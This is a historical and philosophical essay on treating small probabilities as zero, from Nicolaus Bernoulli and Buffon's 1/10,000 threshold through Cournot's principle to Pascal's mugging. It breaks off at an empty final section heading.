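# Buffon's 1/10,000 threshold and the practice of treating small probabilities as zero

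## Nicolaus Bernoulli's proposal to neglect small probabilities, 1713–1732

In a letter of 1714, the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating small probabilities as zero, but he never managed to say how small they had to be. In 1777 the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed that people should count any probability of 1/10,000 or less as zero. That threshold is close to the chance that a man of 56 dies within the day. *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010) gives his text in English. Philosophers now discuss this approach as Nicolausian discounting, a name Bradley Monton gave it in 2019 after Bernoulli. One first sets small probabilities to zero, then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

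### Expected value and moral certainty

The expected value, or expectation, of a gamble is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing has an expected value of 1/2 · 20,000 + 1/2 · 0 = 10,000 ducats. Mathematicians around 1700 took that figure to be the ticket's fair price. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli (1954) used this ticket to argue against the rule in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation of his 1738 paper. He thought a very poor man could reasonably sell it for 9,000 ducats, but a rich man would be making a mistake if he refused to buy it at that price. His reason was that the same payoff can differ in utility, which is how good it is for the person who receives it. A thousand ducats has more utility for a pauper than for a rich man. Expected utility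 is calculated in the same way as expected value, but with payoffs measured by utility instead of money.

The idea of ignoring small probabilities has a separate source in the notion of moral certainty. Hubert (2023), in *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality*, traces the term to the French theologian Jean Gerson (1363–1429), who wanted to reassure Christians who were so anxious about sin that they could not act without complete knowledge. Nicolaus's uncle Jakob Bernoulli attached numbers to it in his *Ars Conjectandi*, published in 1713, eight years after his death. In the book's fourth part, translated as *On the Law of Large Numbers* (Bernoulli 2005), he called a thing morally certain when its probability is so close to complete certainty that nobody can perceive the difference. He called a thing morally impossible when its probability is only as large as that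 difference, so if a probability of 999/1000 counts as moral certainty, something with a probability of 1/1000 is morally impossible.

Complete certainty is rare, and Jakob held that people must in practice treat the morally certain as certain. He wanted the authorities to set the limit for moral certainty, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000, so that judges would have a firm standard when passing sentence. He did not choose between the two figures, and Hubert takes him to mean that the right number may depend on the setting.

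Nicolaus knew this work well, having written his 1709 law thesis on applying his uncle's methods to legal questions and supplied the foreword to *Ars Conjectandi*. But Jakob's limit was for judges deciding when to stop doubting a fact. Nicolaus would soon apply the idea to pricing gambles, where it is much less obvious that one may ignore an improbable outcome, because its prize may be enormous.

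### The die game and the letter of 1714

Bernoulli and Montmort's *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), translated by Richard Pulskamp, begins with a letter of 9 September 1713 in which Nicolaus sent some problems to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort. In one of them, B throws an ordinary die until a six appears, and A pays 1 écu if it appears on the first throw, 2 if on the second, 3 if on the third, and so on. Nicolaus asked for B's expectation with these prizes and with others, including the doubling prizes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and the squares 1, 4, 9, 16. Montmort replied that this was not difficult, since one only had to sum the series. He was right about the squares, which give an expectation of 66 écus, but he seems not to have tried the doubling prizes.

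On 20 February 1714, Nicolaus calculated B's expectation in both games for him, using a shortcut. Let x be B's expectation at the start, and y his expectation after the first throw fails. The first throw has a 1 in 6 chance of winning 1 écu and otherwise leaves him with y, so x = (1 + 5y)/6. In the simple game, the prizes after a failed throw are 2, 3, 4 and so on, each 1 écu more than before, so y = x + 1 and x = 6. In the doubling game, they are 2, 4, 8 and so on, each twice what it was before, so y = 2x. This gives x = (1 + 10x)/6, and x = −1/4.

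A game in which B can only win would then be worth less than nothing. The shortcut goes wrong because it assumes that x is finite. The terms of the sum are 1/6, 5/18, 25/54 and so on, each five thirds of the one before, so they grow without limit. Nicolaus saw that the series gives an infinite expectation. He also saw that B would lose every time if he paid that amount to play, because a six is sure to turn up after some finite number of throws and the prize is then finite.

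He concluded from this that the expectation is not always the just price. He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however great the expectation they can give. He applied this to finite sums too. He suspected that even the 6 écus of the simple game might be too much, and he thought that in a lottery with one or two very large prizes and a very large number of tickets, a ticket was worth less than its share of the prize money.

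Some invented figures make the lottery remark concrete. Suppose 50,000 tickets compete for one prize of 40,000 écus and 10,000 prizes of 1 écu. The prizes total 50,000 écus, so each ticket has an expected value of 1 écu. If the chance of winning the great prize is treated as zero, a ticket is worth 10,000/50,000, or 1/5 of an écu. That may well be how a cautious buyer feels about it, but it is awkward as a just price, because an organizer who sold every ticket at 1/5 of an écu would take in 10,000 écus and pay out 50,000. The organizer is certain to pay the great prize, however small each buyer's chance of winning it.

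Montmort accepted the answer of 6 but could not believe in an infinite advantage or bring himself to abandon the rule of expectation. He promised a full treatment in 1715, pleaded in 1716 that he was absent-minded and lazy, and died in 1719 without sending one.

Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, thinks that Nicolaus designed the game to find out what level of probability counts as morally impossible. This is a reasonable guess, given his family's work on probability, but the early letters offer little support for it. In 1713 Nicolaus promised Montmort only something curious. In 1714 he used the words "morally impossible" just once, for a die that never shows a six in any finite number of throws, which has a probability of exactly zero.

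### Cramer's coin

On 21 May 1728 Gabriel Cramer, a young mathematician from Geneva, wrote to Nicolaus from London with a simpler version of the problem. A tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays B 1 écu if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on, doubling with each toss. This is the St. Petersburg game, named after the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, where Daniel Bernoulli published his paper on it.

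| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize (écus) | Probability × prize | Chance of this prize or a larger one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 16 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 32 | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| n | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 1/2 | 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ |

Each further toss halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every row adds the same 1/2 écu. Forty rows add up to 20 écus and two thousand rows to 1,000. The rows never end, so the expected value is infinite, although every prize B might receive is finite. Yet Cramer observed that no person of good sense would pay even 20 écus to play, and anyone who did would lose money 31 times in 32. The accepted theory implies that B should pay any price to play, which seems absurd, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*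 points out that this is not strictly a contradiction.

Cramer argued that the discrepancy arises because mathematicians value money by its quantity, while sensible people value it by the use they can make of it. If every sum above 2²⁴ écus (about 16.8 million) pleases a man no more than 2²⁴ does, the first 24 tosses contribute 12 écus to the game's value and all the later ones together contribute 1, for a total of 13. If pleasure instead grows as the square root of the sum, the fair price is about 2.9 écus. Daniel Bernoulli independently reached a similar theory. He assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes the game worth 2 ducats to someone with nothing, about 3 to someone with 10 ducats, and about 6 to someone with 1,000.

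### The threshold of 1/32

Nicolaus answered Cramer on 3 July 1728 that diminishing pleasure solved only part of the problem. It shows why nobody should pay an infinite price but not, he thought, why people refuse to pay 20 écus. The ordinary player, he said, does not compare the pleasure of 20 million with that of 100 million. The player sees that if he pays 20 he will very probably lose, and he treats the loss as certain and the win as impossible. Nicolaus presented this as an observation but gave no evidence for it, and a man who values the game at Cramer's 2.9 écus has ample reason to refuse 20 without regarding any outcome as impossible.

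If people treat small probabilities as zero, then finding the just price requires knowing how small a probability must be for them to do so. Nicolaus declared this impossible to determine. He wrote that the limits have "a certain latitude" and that there is no reason to neglect a probability of 1/100 but not one of 1/99. Any exact threshold makes this kind of distinction between some pair of nearly equal probabilities. If the threshold falls between 1/100 and 1/99, a 1/99 chance of a million écus counts for about 10,101 écus, while a 1/100 chance of a million counts for nothing.

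So he started from behavior, assuming that a man of good sense refuses to pay 20 écus to play because he is sure of receiving less. This man must then regard prizes of 32, 64, 128 écus and more as morally impossible. Their combined probability is 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + … = 1/32, so he treats a probability of 1/32 as zero and one of 31/32 as certainty. But the 16-écu prize also has a probability of 1/32, so it must be neglected too. That leaves four rows of the table, each contributing 1/2 écu, for an expected value of 2 écus.

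Nicolaus was not sure of this and added an alternative in which the man judges each prize separately, taking those under 20 écus to be possible and larger ones to be impossible. The largest probability treated as zero is then 1/64, for the 32-écu prize. The 16-écu prize, with probability 1/32, should therefore stay, and the total should be 2 1/2. But the letter in the Bernoulli and Montmort correspondence has a zero in front of the 16 and again a total of 2, which looks like a slip. When Nicolaus repeated the single-prize argument to Daniel in 1732, he included the 16-écu prize and got 2 1/2. Neugebauer accordingly reads him as treating probabilities of 1/64 and below as zero, which fits the 1732 letter but not the combined argument of 1728.

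The combined argument is also inconsistent, because Nicolaus measured his limit of 1/32 on a whole group of prizes and then applied it to a single prize. If he had kept judging groups, he would have considered the chance of winning 16 écus or more. That chance is 1/16, which is above the limit, so he would have kept the 16-écu prize. If the prizes are judged consistently, either in groups or singly, the game is worth 2 1/2 écus.

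The two methods can still give different results in other cases. Suppose A pays the 1-écu prize from one of 32 purses, picked at random. The prize has a probability of 1/2, but each purse has a probability of only 1/64, so someone who judged each case separately would have to neglect all 32. The chance of winning 1 écu or more does not depend on the number of purses, so the other method is unaffected.

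A more serious weakness is that the threshold depends entirely on the 20 écus, which Cramer had mentioned as an obviously excessive price. The same man would surely refuse to pay 10 écus too. If he refused because he thought prizes of 16 and upwards impossible, the limit would be 1/16. Even 1/32 is a large probability to ignore, far above either limit Jakob had suggested. Daniel Bernoulli reckoned that five ships in a hundred were lost between Amsterdam and Petersburg at the bad time of year, and he thought insurance sensible for any merchant below a certain fortune. If the figure had been three in a hundred, just under 1/32, a merchant who followed Nicolaus's man of good sense would have paid nothing to insure his cargo.

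The exact threshold hardly matters for the coin game. Jakob's 1/100 leaves six rows and a value of 3 écus, while his 1/1000 leaves nine rows and a value of 4 1/2. To make the game worth 20 écus, one would have to count probabilities down to about one in a trillion. Nicolaus could therefore explain why people would refuse to pay 20 écus without settling on a threshold, but he needed one to name a just price.

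Cramer replied from Leiden on 27 September 1728. He wrote that he had never claimed to know why other people refuse, and had wanted a reason that would persuade himself. His method was also easier to apply, because he had only to ask himself what degree of riches would satisfy him, whereas he could never fix "to what point a probability becomes zero or certitude". Although he could base his ceiling of 2²⁴ on that answer, it was also a rough figure, rounded for ease of calculation. Doubling it adds just 1/2 écu to the price, exactly as halving the threshold does.

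### The letter of 1732

Daniel at first attributed the paradox to the small probability that the game would last more than 20 or 30 throws. Nicolaus told him in February 1729 that this did not settle whether it was right to give an infinite sum for the game. In July 1731 Daniel sent a draft of his theory of utility. Nicolaus answered on 5 April 1732 that the theory was most ingenious but did not address the question. He wanted to know what one player owes another in justice for the game to be fair, and he thought the pleasure a player takes in his winnings had no bearing on that. Daniel's price changes with the buyer's wealth, but a judge could hardly set the fair price of a game by how rich the buyer is. The objection has some force, though it also applies to Nicolaus, who had derived his own figure from what a man of good sense is willing to pay.

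A better reason for doubting the solution by the value of money came two centuries later, in 1934, when the mathematician Karl Menger showed that larger prizes can restore the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as generally accepted among decision theorists. Suppose utility is the square root of the prize, as Cramer proposed, and the prizes are 1, 4, 16, 64 écus, quadrupling each time. Their square roots are 1, 2, 4, 8, so each row again adds 1/2 and the expected utility is infinite. A ceiling on utility, like Cramer's 2²⁴, prevents this. So does a threshold on probability, because it leaves the same few rows however large the later prizes become.

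Nicolaus told Daniel that the reasoning behind his own proposal was "not too exact", and that combining it with Daniel's and Cramer's ideas might determine the value of the game exactly. He did not show how, and no later letter from him on the game survives.

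## Buffon's argument from the fear of death, 1777

Nicolaus had derived his threshold from the same coin game he wanted to explain. Buffon looked for a threshold outside gambling, in people's attitude to their own death. He makes this argument in articles III to IX of his essay. The *Œuvres complètes de Buffon* contains both the French text and the mortality table the argument relies on.

1. Physical certainty is the almost infinite probability that something which has never failed to happen will happen again. Each sunrise doubles the odds on the next one. After 6,000 years, or 2,190,000 days, the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow are 2^2,189,999 to 1.
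2. Moral certainty is much weaker. It lies somewhere on a long line between doubt and physical certainty, and to place it one needs a unit of measurement.
3. Death affects people more than anything else they might fear. The probability of death that they fail to fear can therefore serve as the unit for all other fears, and for hopes too, since a hope differs from a fear only as a positive number differs from a negative one.
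4. According to the mortality table, the odds are 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 will live more than a day.
5. A healthy man of that age, with his reason mature and his experience complete, has no fear of dying within 24 hours.
6. Any probability as small as this, or smaller, must therefore count as zero, and odds of more than 10,000 to 1 amount to full moral certainty.

The sunrise figure has about 659,000 digits, but the threshold does not depend on it. Buffon also used the doubling rule to calculate how many repetitions make a natural effect morally certain. If something of unknown cause has happened 13 times in a row, the odds that it will happen again are 8,192 to 1. After 14 times they are 16,384 to 1, which passes his threshold. He limited this to effects with a constant cause, so it does not apply to cards, where one that has won three times is no more likely to win a fourth. He gave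 no real argument for the doubling, which matches the odds against a fair coin landing the same way every time.

### The man of 56

Buffon's table covers 23,994 deaths. Of these people, 5,031 were still alive at 56 and 174 died in the following year, which left 4,857. If the deaths fall evenly over the year, 174/365 of a death occurs each day, and the odds against dying on a given day are 4,857 ÷ (174/365), or about 10,189 to 1. A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the day is therefore 1/10,190.

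Buffon's odds are approximate. He complained that country priests recorded ages only roughly, entering 60 for a man who had died at 59 or 61, and he smoothed the numbers in groups of five years. One fewer death at 56 would have changed the odds to about 10,250 to 1.

The choice of age matters far more. The same calculation for other ages in his table gives these results:

| Age | Alive at that age | Deaths in the next year | Odds against dying within a day |
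|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9,395 | 151 | 22,345 to 1 |
| 50 | 6,034 | 163 | 13,147 to 1 |
| 56 | 5,031 | 174 | 10,189 to 1 |
| 57 | 4,857 | 177 | 9,651 to 1 |
| 60 | 4,318 | 185 | 8,154 to 1 |
| 70 | 2,405 | 189 | 4,280 to 1 |

Fifty-six is the last age at which the odds against dying within a day exceed 10,000 to 1, so Buffon may have chosen the number before the age. His stated reason was that a man of 56 has reached full maturity of reason. But a man of 70 presumably has too, and if he also does not fear dying that day, the threshold should be about 1/4,300. The choice of a day is also questionable. A man of 56 has a chance of about 1/1,456 of dying within a week and 1/340 of dying within 30 days, and a healthy man probably does not dread those either. At best, then, the absence of fear shows that the threshold is at least 1/10,000, but gives no reason to set it there rather than higher.

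### From the absence of fear to the absence of a reason

Buffon moves from an observation about what men feel (step 5) to a rule about what they should feel (step 6). He combined the two when he wrote of any smaller probability that "it must be, and it is in fact for us, absolutely zero". The rule follows only with a further premise, that men of 56 are right to be unafraid. He seems to have intended his remark about mature reason to supply this premise.

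There are other explanations for their calm. A man can do little about most of the ways he might die today, so worrying would be useless, and he has already lived through some 20,000 days. The risk may also be above zero but too small to be worth much thought. By Buffon's table, a man of 56 has on average about 14 years left, so a 1/10,190 chance of losing them shortens his life by about half a day on average. Someone who gave every probability its full weight could be unworried by that risk and still pay a little to remove it.

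That person would also take more notice of the same probability of something much worse. Buffon ruled this case out by assuming that nothing affects people more than death. The assumption is doubtful even as a claim about fear, since many parents would dread their children's death more than their own. And if the assumption is right, Buffon has shown only that a 1/10,000 chance of a limited loss matters little, which anyone who calculates expected utility would accept.

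Buffon raised two objections to his own argument. One is that people do take precautions against sudden death. A man who accepts a large deposit from a friend writes a note of it the same day, and a man who loves someone would blame himself for delaying even a day in securing that person's happiness. Buffon replied that people often do more for others than for themselves. The note is a matter of honesty and gives the owner peace of mind, while the lover hurries because everyone wants to enjoy things as early as possible. This reply may hold for the lover, but it works less well for the note, because a note written tomorrow would usually do just as well unless the man dies tonight. If a chance of 1/10,000 should not trouble anyone, the owner of the money does not need a note for his peace of mind.

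He thought the other objection was stronger. People flatter themselves, so it takes a smaller probability to make them hope than to make them afraid, and a measure based on fear may not fit hope. Perhaps neither feeling follows probability closely enough to provide a measure. Buffon answered that he was measuring the reasons for these feelings, not the feelings themselves, and that a wise man considers only the probability. This meets the objection but seriously weakens his own argument, because his only evidence for 1/10,000 was an absence of fear, and people's calm can be out of proportion to their reasons, just as their hopes can.

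### Daniel Bernoulli's letter and Gibbon's lottery

Buffon had tried the idea out on Daniel Bernoulli, whose reply of March 1762 he printed in a footnote. Bernoulli approved of the method but thought it led to 1/100,000, because the table includes people who are already ill, and they are certainly not free of fear. Buffon conceded that the odds for a healthy man might be a little better than 10,000 to 1, but denied that they were anywhere near 100,000 to 1. He added that the difference did not affect his main conclusions.

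Neither man had separate figures for healthy people, but Bernoulli's correction is plausible. Among 100,000 men of 56, about ten will die within the day. For his figure to be right, roughly nine of them must already be ill that morning, which seems likely because only accidents and sudden seizures kill a man who wakes up well. Step 5 specifies a healthy man, so step 4 should use a healthy man's risk, not the average. Buffon was right that the change hardly matters in the coin game, where it adds only 1 1/2 écus to the price, but it would matter a great deal to someone with a 1/50,000 chance of a fortune.

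The historian Edward Gibbon agreed with Buffon that people disregard the possibility of dying within the day, but he disputed the rule that Buffon drew from this. In *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* (1796), he called their courage the effect of "thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He asked whether his readers would be perfectly at ease if a public lottery were picking a victim for immediate death and their own name were on one of the 10,000 tickets.

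In article XX of the essay, Buffon wrote that the weakest man could draw "sans aucune émotion" (without any emotion) if one ticket of death lay among 10,000 tickets of life, and that a firm man should draw without fear if it lay among 1,000. He offered this to illustrate his rule, but it reads more like a prediction, and probably a false one. The 1-in-10,000 lottery carries almost exactly the risk that the man of 56 runs every day. If he is calm about the daily risk but uneasy about the lottery, his calm depends on what he is thinking about and is little evidence of the size of the risk.

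Gibbon's example does not prove that the unease is justified. Buffon could reply that the lottery is frightening only because it is vivid, and that a wise man would get over it. But he would then have to say that a wise man should not pay a single écu to have his name removed from the draw, which is much harder to accept than the remark that people do not go about in fear of death.

### How the daily risk adds up

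The man of 56 faces a 1/10,190 chance of dying each day, which over 365 days comes to 1 − (10,189/10,190)^365, or about 3.5%. This is the table's yearly figure, since 174 of 5,031 people die within the year (3.46%, or 1 in 29). Of the same 5,031 people, 1,856 (37%) die before they reach 66. If the daily chance were really zero, the chances over one year and ten years would also be zero.

Buffon could reply that a decision about the coming year calls for the year's risk, which is far above his threshold. But people often make such decisions one day at a time. Suppose a man without a will asks himself each morning whether to make it today or tomorrow. Waiting a day adds a risk of only 1/10,190, which he should ignore under the rule, so any small inconvenience justifies the delay. After a year of this he has run a 1 in 29 chance of dying without a will, which he would never have agreed to in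 advance. The same difficulty arises in the death lottery. Someone who accepted one écu a day to hold one of its 10,000 tickets would collect 365 écus in a year if he survived, but would have a 3.6% chance of being killed. With Buffon's 1,000 tickets for the firm man, the chance would be about 31%.

Buffon himself used repetition to make the opposite point. He imagined a man who buys one ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a single prize. Buffon argued that the man's hope is zero, because he has no more reason to expect the prize than to fear death within the day. If the man keeps hoping and buys a new ticket every day, someone could correct him by betting him, at even odds, that he will die before he wins.

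Buffon would probably win the bet against a man of 56. The man would need to buy daily tickets for about 19 years to have an even chance of the prize, and by Buffon's table he has an even chance of dying within a little over 13. A year-by-year calculation from the table gives him about a 63% chance of dying first. That leaves a 37% chance of winning, which is hard to reconcile with treating every ticket as worthless. Buffon would probably lose against a man of 30, who has an even chance of living another 28 years and about a 57% chance of winning the prize before he dies.

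The wager therefore shows that winning the prize is about as unlikely as dying, since the two events have nearly the same daily probability. It does not show that either probability is zero. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on their price and the size of the prize, and Buffon mentioned neither. Later in the essay he admitted that hope is a real good in itself, however small the probability, and that most people are happier for having it. A ticket might be worth buying for that reason alone, though he plainly thought that the wise could do without.

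### Buffon's price for the St. Petersburg game

In articles XV to XX, Buffon applied his threshold to the coin game. He said the infinite expectation conflicts with common sense because very small probabilities count as zero and because, as Cramer had argued, additional money is worth less as the amount grows. He also pointed out that no one could pay the larger prizes. The thirtieth is more than 500 million écus, perhaps as much money as there was in all of France, so before making any other correction he stopped the sum at 30 terms, which add up to 15 écus.

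He then tried to find the price by experiment, having a child toss the coin until 2,048 games were complete. Hey and colleagues believe this was the first statistical experiment on record.

| Prize (écus) | Games recorded | Games expected | Total paid (écus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,061 | 1,024 | 1,061 |
| 2 | 494 | 512 | 988 |
| 4 | 232 | 256 | 928 |
| 8 | 137 | 128 | 1,096 |
| 16 | 56 | 64 | 896 |
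| 32 | 29 | 32 | 928 |
| 64 | 25 | 16 | 1,600 |
| 128 | 8 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 256 | 6 | 4 | 1,536 |
| 512 or more | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 2,048 | 2,048 | 10,057 |

The average was 10,057/2,048, or 4.91 écus, and Buffon concluded that the game is worth about 5. But the average depends on the number of games played. In 2,048 games, each of the first eleven prizes should bring in a total of 1,024 écus, or about 5 1/2 écus per game for all eleven. Doubling the number of games adds another prize that should turn up and raises the average by 1/2 écu, so 256 games give about 4 écus per game and 1,048,576 games about 10. Buffon's result was also a little low by luck. No game lasted beyond the ninth toss, which happens in fewer than 2% of runs of 2,048 games, and a single prize of 1,024 écus would have raised the average by half an écu.

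Buffon saw the difficulty about the number of games. He replied that playing a million games is morally impossible, because at two minutes each and six hours a day they would take more than 13 years. He added that 5 écus is the middle value between playing once and playing as often as anyone could. This gives someone who is about to play once little reason to pay 5 écus.

A cut-off at 1/10,000 does not give the figure of 5 écus that it was supposed to confirm. The thirteenth prize has a probability of 1/8,192 and the fourteenth 1/16,384, so 13 terms remain and the game is worth 6 1/2 écus. Buffon did not give this result. He argued instead that because the fear of death is so much stronger than any other feeling, a hope or fear with a probability of 1/1,000 is already "almost" zero. The tenth prize has a probability of 1/1,024, so he ended the sum at the tenth term and got 5 écus. But 1/1,024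 is also below 1/1,000, so a strict reading leaves nine terms and 4 1/2 écus. He could have justified keeping the tenth term by using the chance of winning the tenth prize or a larger one, which is 1/512, but he did not.

Buffon seems to have chosen 1/1,000 because it gave the answer he already had. His argument for it also undermines the idea of a single threshold. If weaker feelings justify ignoring larger probabilities, then the threshold depends on what is at stake, and a large enough prize might deserve attention at 1/10,000 or well below. Yet in article XXII Buffon dropped the "almost" and wrote that below 1/1,000 hope is nil however large the promised sum, because any number multiplied by zero is zero.

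A similar problem arises when Buffon's two causes are combined. To allow for the declining value of money, he assumed that each doubling of a sum multiplies its benefit by only 9/5, a ratio he picked so that the whole infinite series would add up to 5. The threshold of 1/1,000 also gives 5, without any allowance for the value of money. If both causes are at work, as he said, the calculation should include both, and the first ten terms then add up to only about 3.3.

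### What Buffon owed to Nicolaus

Buffon wrote that he first heard of the game from Cramer on a visit to Geneva in 1730, and that Cramer told him Nicolaus had earlier proposed it to Montmort. Ducel's *Introduction à la pensée mathématique de Buffon* places the visit in August and September 1731, following Françoise Weil's edition of the letters between Buffon and Cramer. Buffon also printed the solution he had left with Cramer, which he dated 3 October 1730. It rests entirely on the value of money and the difference between what a man needs and what he can spare, and doesn't mention a threshold or small probabilities.

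Cramer had known of Nicolaus's proposal since July 1728. Hey and colleagues think it very likely that Buffon knew of it too, and they note that one may criticize him for not mentioning those letters. But the evidence shows only that Buffon could have learned of it. Cramer preferred his own solution, so he had little reason to recommend Nicolaus's to a visitor, and if he did mention it, Buffon did not use it in the solution he wrote down at the time.

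The earliest dated trace of Buffon's threshold is a letter Daniel Bernoulli wrote in 1762. Ducel suggests that Buffon may have compiled the essay at about that time, and that he probably revised the articles on the coin game around 1764. Daniel had read his cousin Nicolaus's proposal in the letter of 1732, but in the passage of the 1762 letter that Buffon printed, he treated the principle as Buffon's own and did not mention Nicolaus. Buffon named Nicolaus only as the man who had posed the problem. Buffon's use of a mortality table to set the number, at least, has no precedent in Nicolaus's letters on the game.

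## Later thresholds, from Condorcet to Monton

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proposed a threshold of 1/144,768, about a fourteenth of Buffon's. Kosonen (2022) explains in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that this was the difference between a 47-year-old man's probability of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old man's, and that Condorcet chose it because he thought the difference would not keep anyone awake at night.

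Buffon had looked for a total risk that people do not fear, while Condorcet looked for an increase in risk that does not trouble them. An increase is closer to what people have to decide about, because a choice usually adds to a danger that already exists. A man wondering whether to cross a river in a small boat, for example, wants to know how much the trip adds to his risk of dying that day. But the increase Condorcet used, between the ages of 37 and 47, is spread over ten years, which may be enough to explain why it does not trouble people.

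Condorcet's ages are as hard to justify as Buffon's. In Buffon's table, the daily risk of death is about 1/18,700 higher at 56 than at 30, and men of 56 presumably don't worry about that difference either.

Diderot, in *Absent (Calculus of probabilities)*, applied Buffon's rule to the legal question of when to presume a missing man dead. He wanted the greatest possible moral certainty, because humanity seemed to require the assumption most favorable to the missing man. Following Buffon, he imagined 10,000 men of the same age and health, one of whom must die today. If 10,000 were too few to free each man from fear, he would take 20,000. One should then presume a man dead only when no more than one of 20,000 such men would still be alive. Only 9,395 people in Buffon's table reach the age of 30, so the family of a man who disappeared at 30 would have to wait until practically everyone in the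 table had died.

### Predicting and deciding

Diderot used the threshold to settle a question of fact, as Jakob Bernoulli had wanted judges to do. Buffon also used it to decide what a gamble is worth. Mathematicians in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries developed the first use much further. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, trace it to Antoine-Augustin Cournot, who argued in 1843 that an event of vanishingly small probability, such as a heavy cone balancing on its point, is physically impossible. He added that probability theory bears on the observable world only because such events do not happen.

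Coin tossing illustrates his reasoning. The theory that a coin is fair does not strictly rule out any series of tosses, not even 10,000 tails in a row, so no observation could refute it. But in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of getting fewer than 4,700 or more than 5,300 heads is only about 2 in a billion. Anyone who treats an event that improbable as impossible can test the theory, and can reject it after counting 5,600 heads.

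This is now known as Cournot's principle. In its strong form, an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen on a given trial. The weak form is only that such events happen very rarely in repeated trials. The event must be singled out in advance because any particular series of 20 coin tosses has a probability of 1/1,048,576, yet one such series occurs every time someone tosses a coin 20 times. The French mathematician Émile Borel accepted the strong form, and in 1939 he called a probability of 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) negligible on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale.

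The strong form would justify Buffon's rule for decisions, since nobody needs to prepare for events that never happen, but it cannot be literally true of every improbable event. In a lottery with two million tickets, one ticket wins, even though each has a chance below Borel's 10⁻⁶ and any of them could have been singled out in advance. The weak form avoids this problem by allowing that improbable events do happen, but it gives no reason to ignore them. If each of 70 million people runs a one-in-a-million risk, about 70 of them will suffer the harm, although each had good grounds for expecting to escape it.

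Payoffs also play no part in Cournot's principle. A homeowner can confidently predict that his house will not burn down this year and still sensibly insure it, because the decision to insure depends on how bad a fire would be as well as how likely it is. A single wrong prediction could ruin him, while a statistician who wrongly rejects the hypothesis that a coin is fair once in 500 million experiments loses very little.

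The threshold seems to have attracted little interest as a decision rule between Condorcet and 1989. Barrington lists about twenty writers who have endorsed ignoring small probabilities, and Borel is the only one from that period.

### Pascal's mugging

Much of the recent interest comes from a story that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, based on earlier discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the story and gives the numbers. A stranger in a dark alley asks Pascal for his wallet and claims to have magical powers to repay him with any finite amount of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at 10⁻¹⁶. The stranger then offers him 10¹⁸ happy days. Pascal values each happy day at 1 unit of utility, the same as his wallet.

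The offer has an expected utility of 10⁻¹⁶ · 10¹⁸ = 100 units, a hundred times the value of the wallet, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Being more skeptical would not have protected him, because if he had put the chance at 10⁻³⁰, the mugger could have offered 10³² days, with the same expected utility.

A common defense of expected utility is that people who maximize it almost certainly do best in the long run, because their average result approaches the expected one. Kosonen objects that this depends on which gambles the long run contains. If Pascal met one such mugger every day, he would wait about 27 trillion years on average for the first honest one, so nobody lives long enough for the average result of such gambles to approach the expected one.

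Pascal's reasoning leads to fanaticism, the view that for any sure good, however great, some tiny chance of a large enough good is better. If every happy day counts equally, a chance p of more than G/p happy days is better than G happy days for certain. A billion happy days for certain would be worse than a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10²⁶ days, which has an expected utility of 10 billion. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with Kosonen, adds that for any bad outcome, some tiny chance of a sufficiently horrible one is worse.

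A cap on utility, like Cramer's ceiling of 2²⁴ écus, would also stop the mugger. If no amount of happy life is worth more than 10¹² units, a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of it is worth at most 1/10,000 of the wallet. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory already require some cap, but she finds the consequences ethically troubling, drawing partly on arguments by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Suppose that saving a certain number of lives already yields 99% of the greatest possible utility. Saving those lives for certain is better than a 98% chance of saving a billion times as many. Near the cap, one extra headache can also outweigh an equally likely gain of a vast number of additional happy lives.

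These objections are strongest when utility measures what is good for everyone. Cramer only capped one man's enjoyment of money, and an extra million écus could plausibly do nothing for someone who already has 17 million. A cap on everyone's good would imply that an extra million lives do not matter because so many other people are already happy, which is much harder to believe. A threshold on probability avoids this, since every life still counts in full.

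Another option is to reduce small probabilities without setting them to zero. Russell considers a version in which Pascal allows for his own errors. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal cannot tell them apart and guesses. Whatever he guesses, the average chance is about 5 · 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger's offer would be worth 1.5 units if Pascal's guess were right. When he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is really worth about 0.75, so he should plan to refuse it. When he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times the reward, so the offer is really worth about 7,500 and he should plan to accept. He therefore gives his wallet only to the muggers who seem less honest. Even in the first case, the correction only halves the value of the offer, so the mugger could get the wallet by doubling the reward. A large enough reward can offset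 any finite reduction, which is a good reason to set the probability to zero instead.

### Permission or requirement

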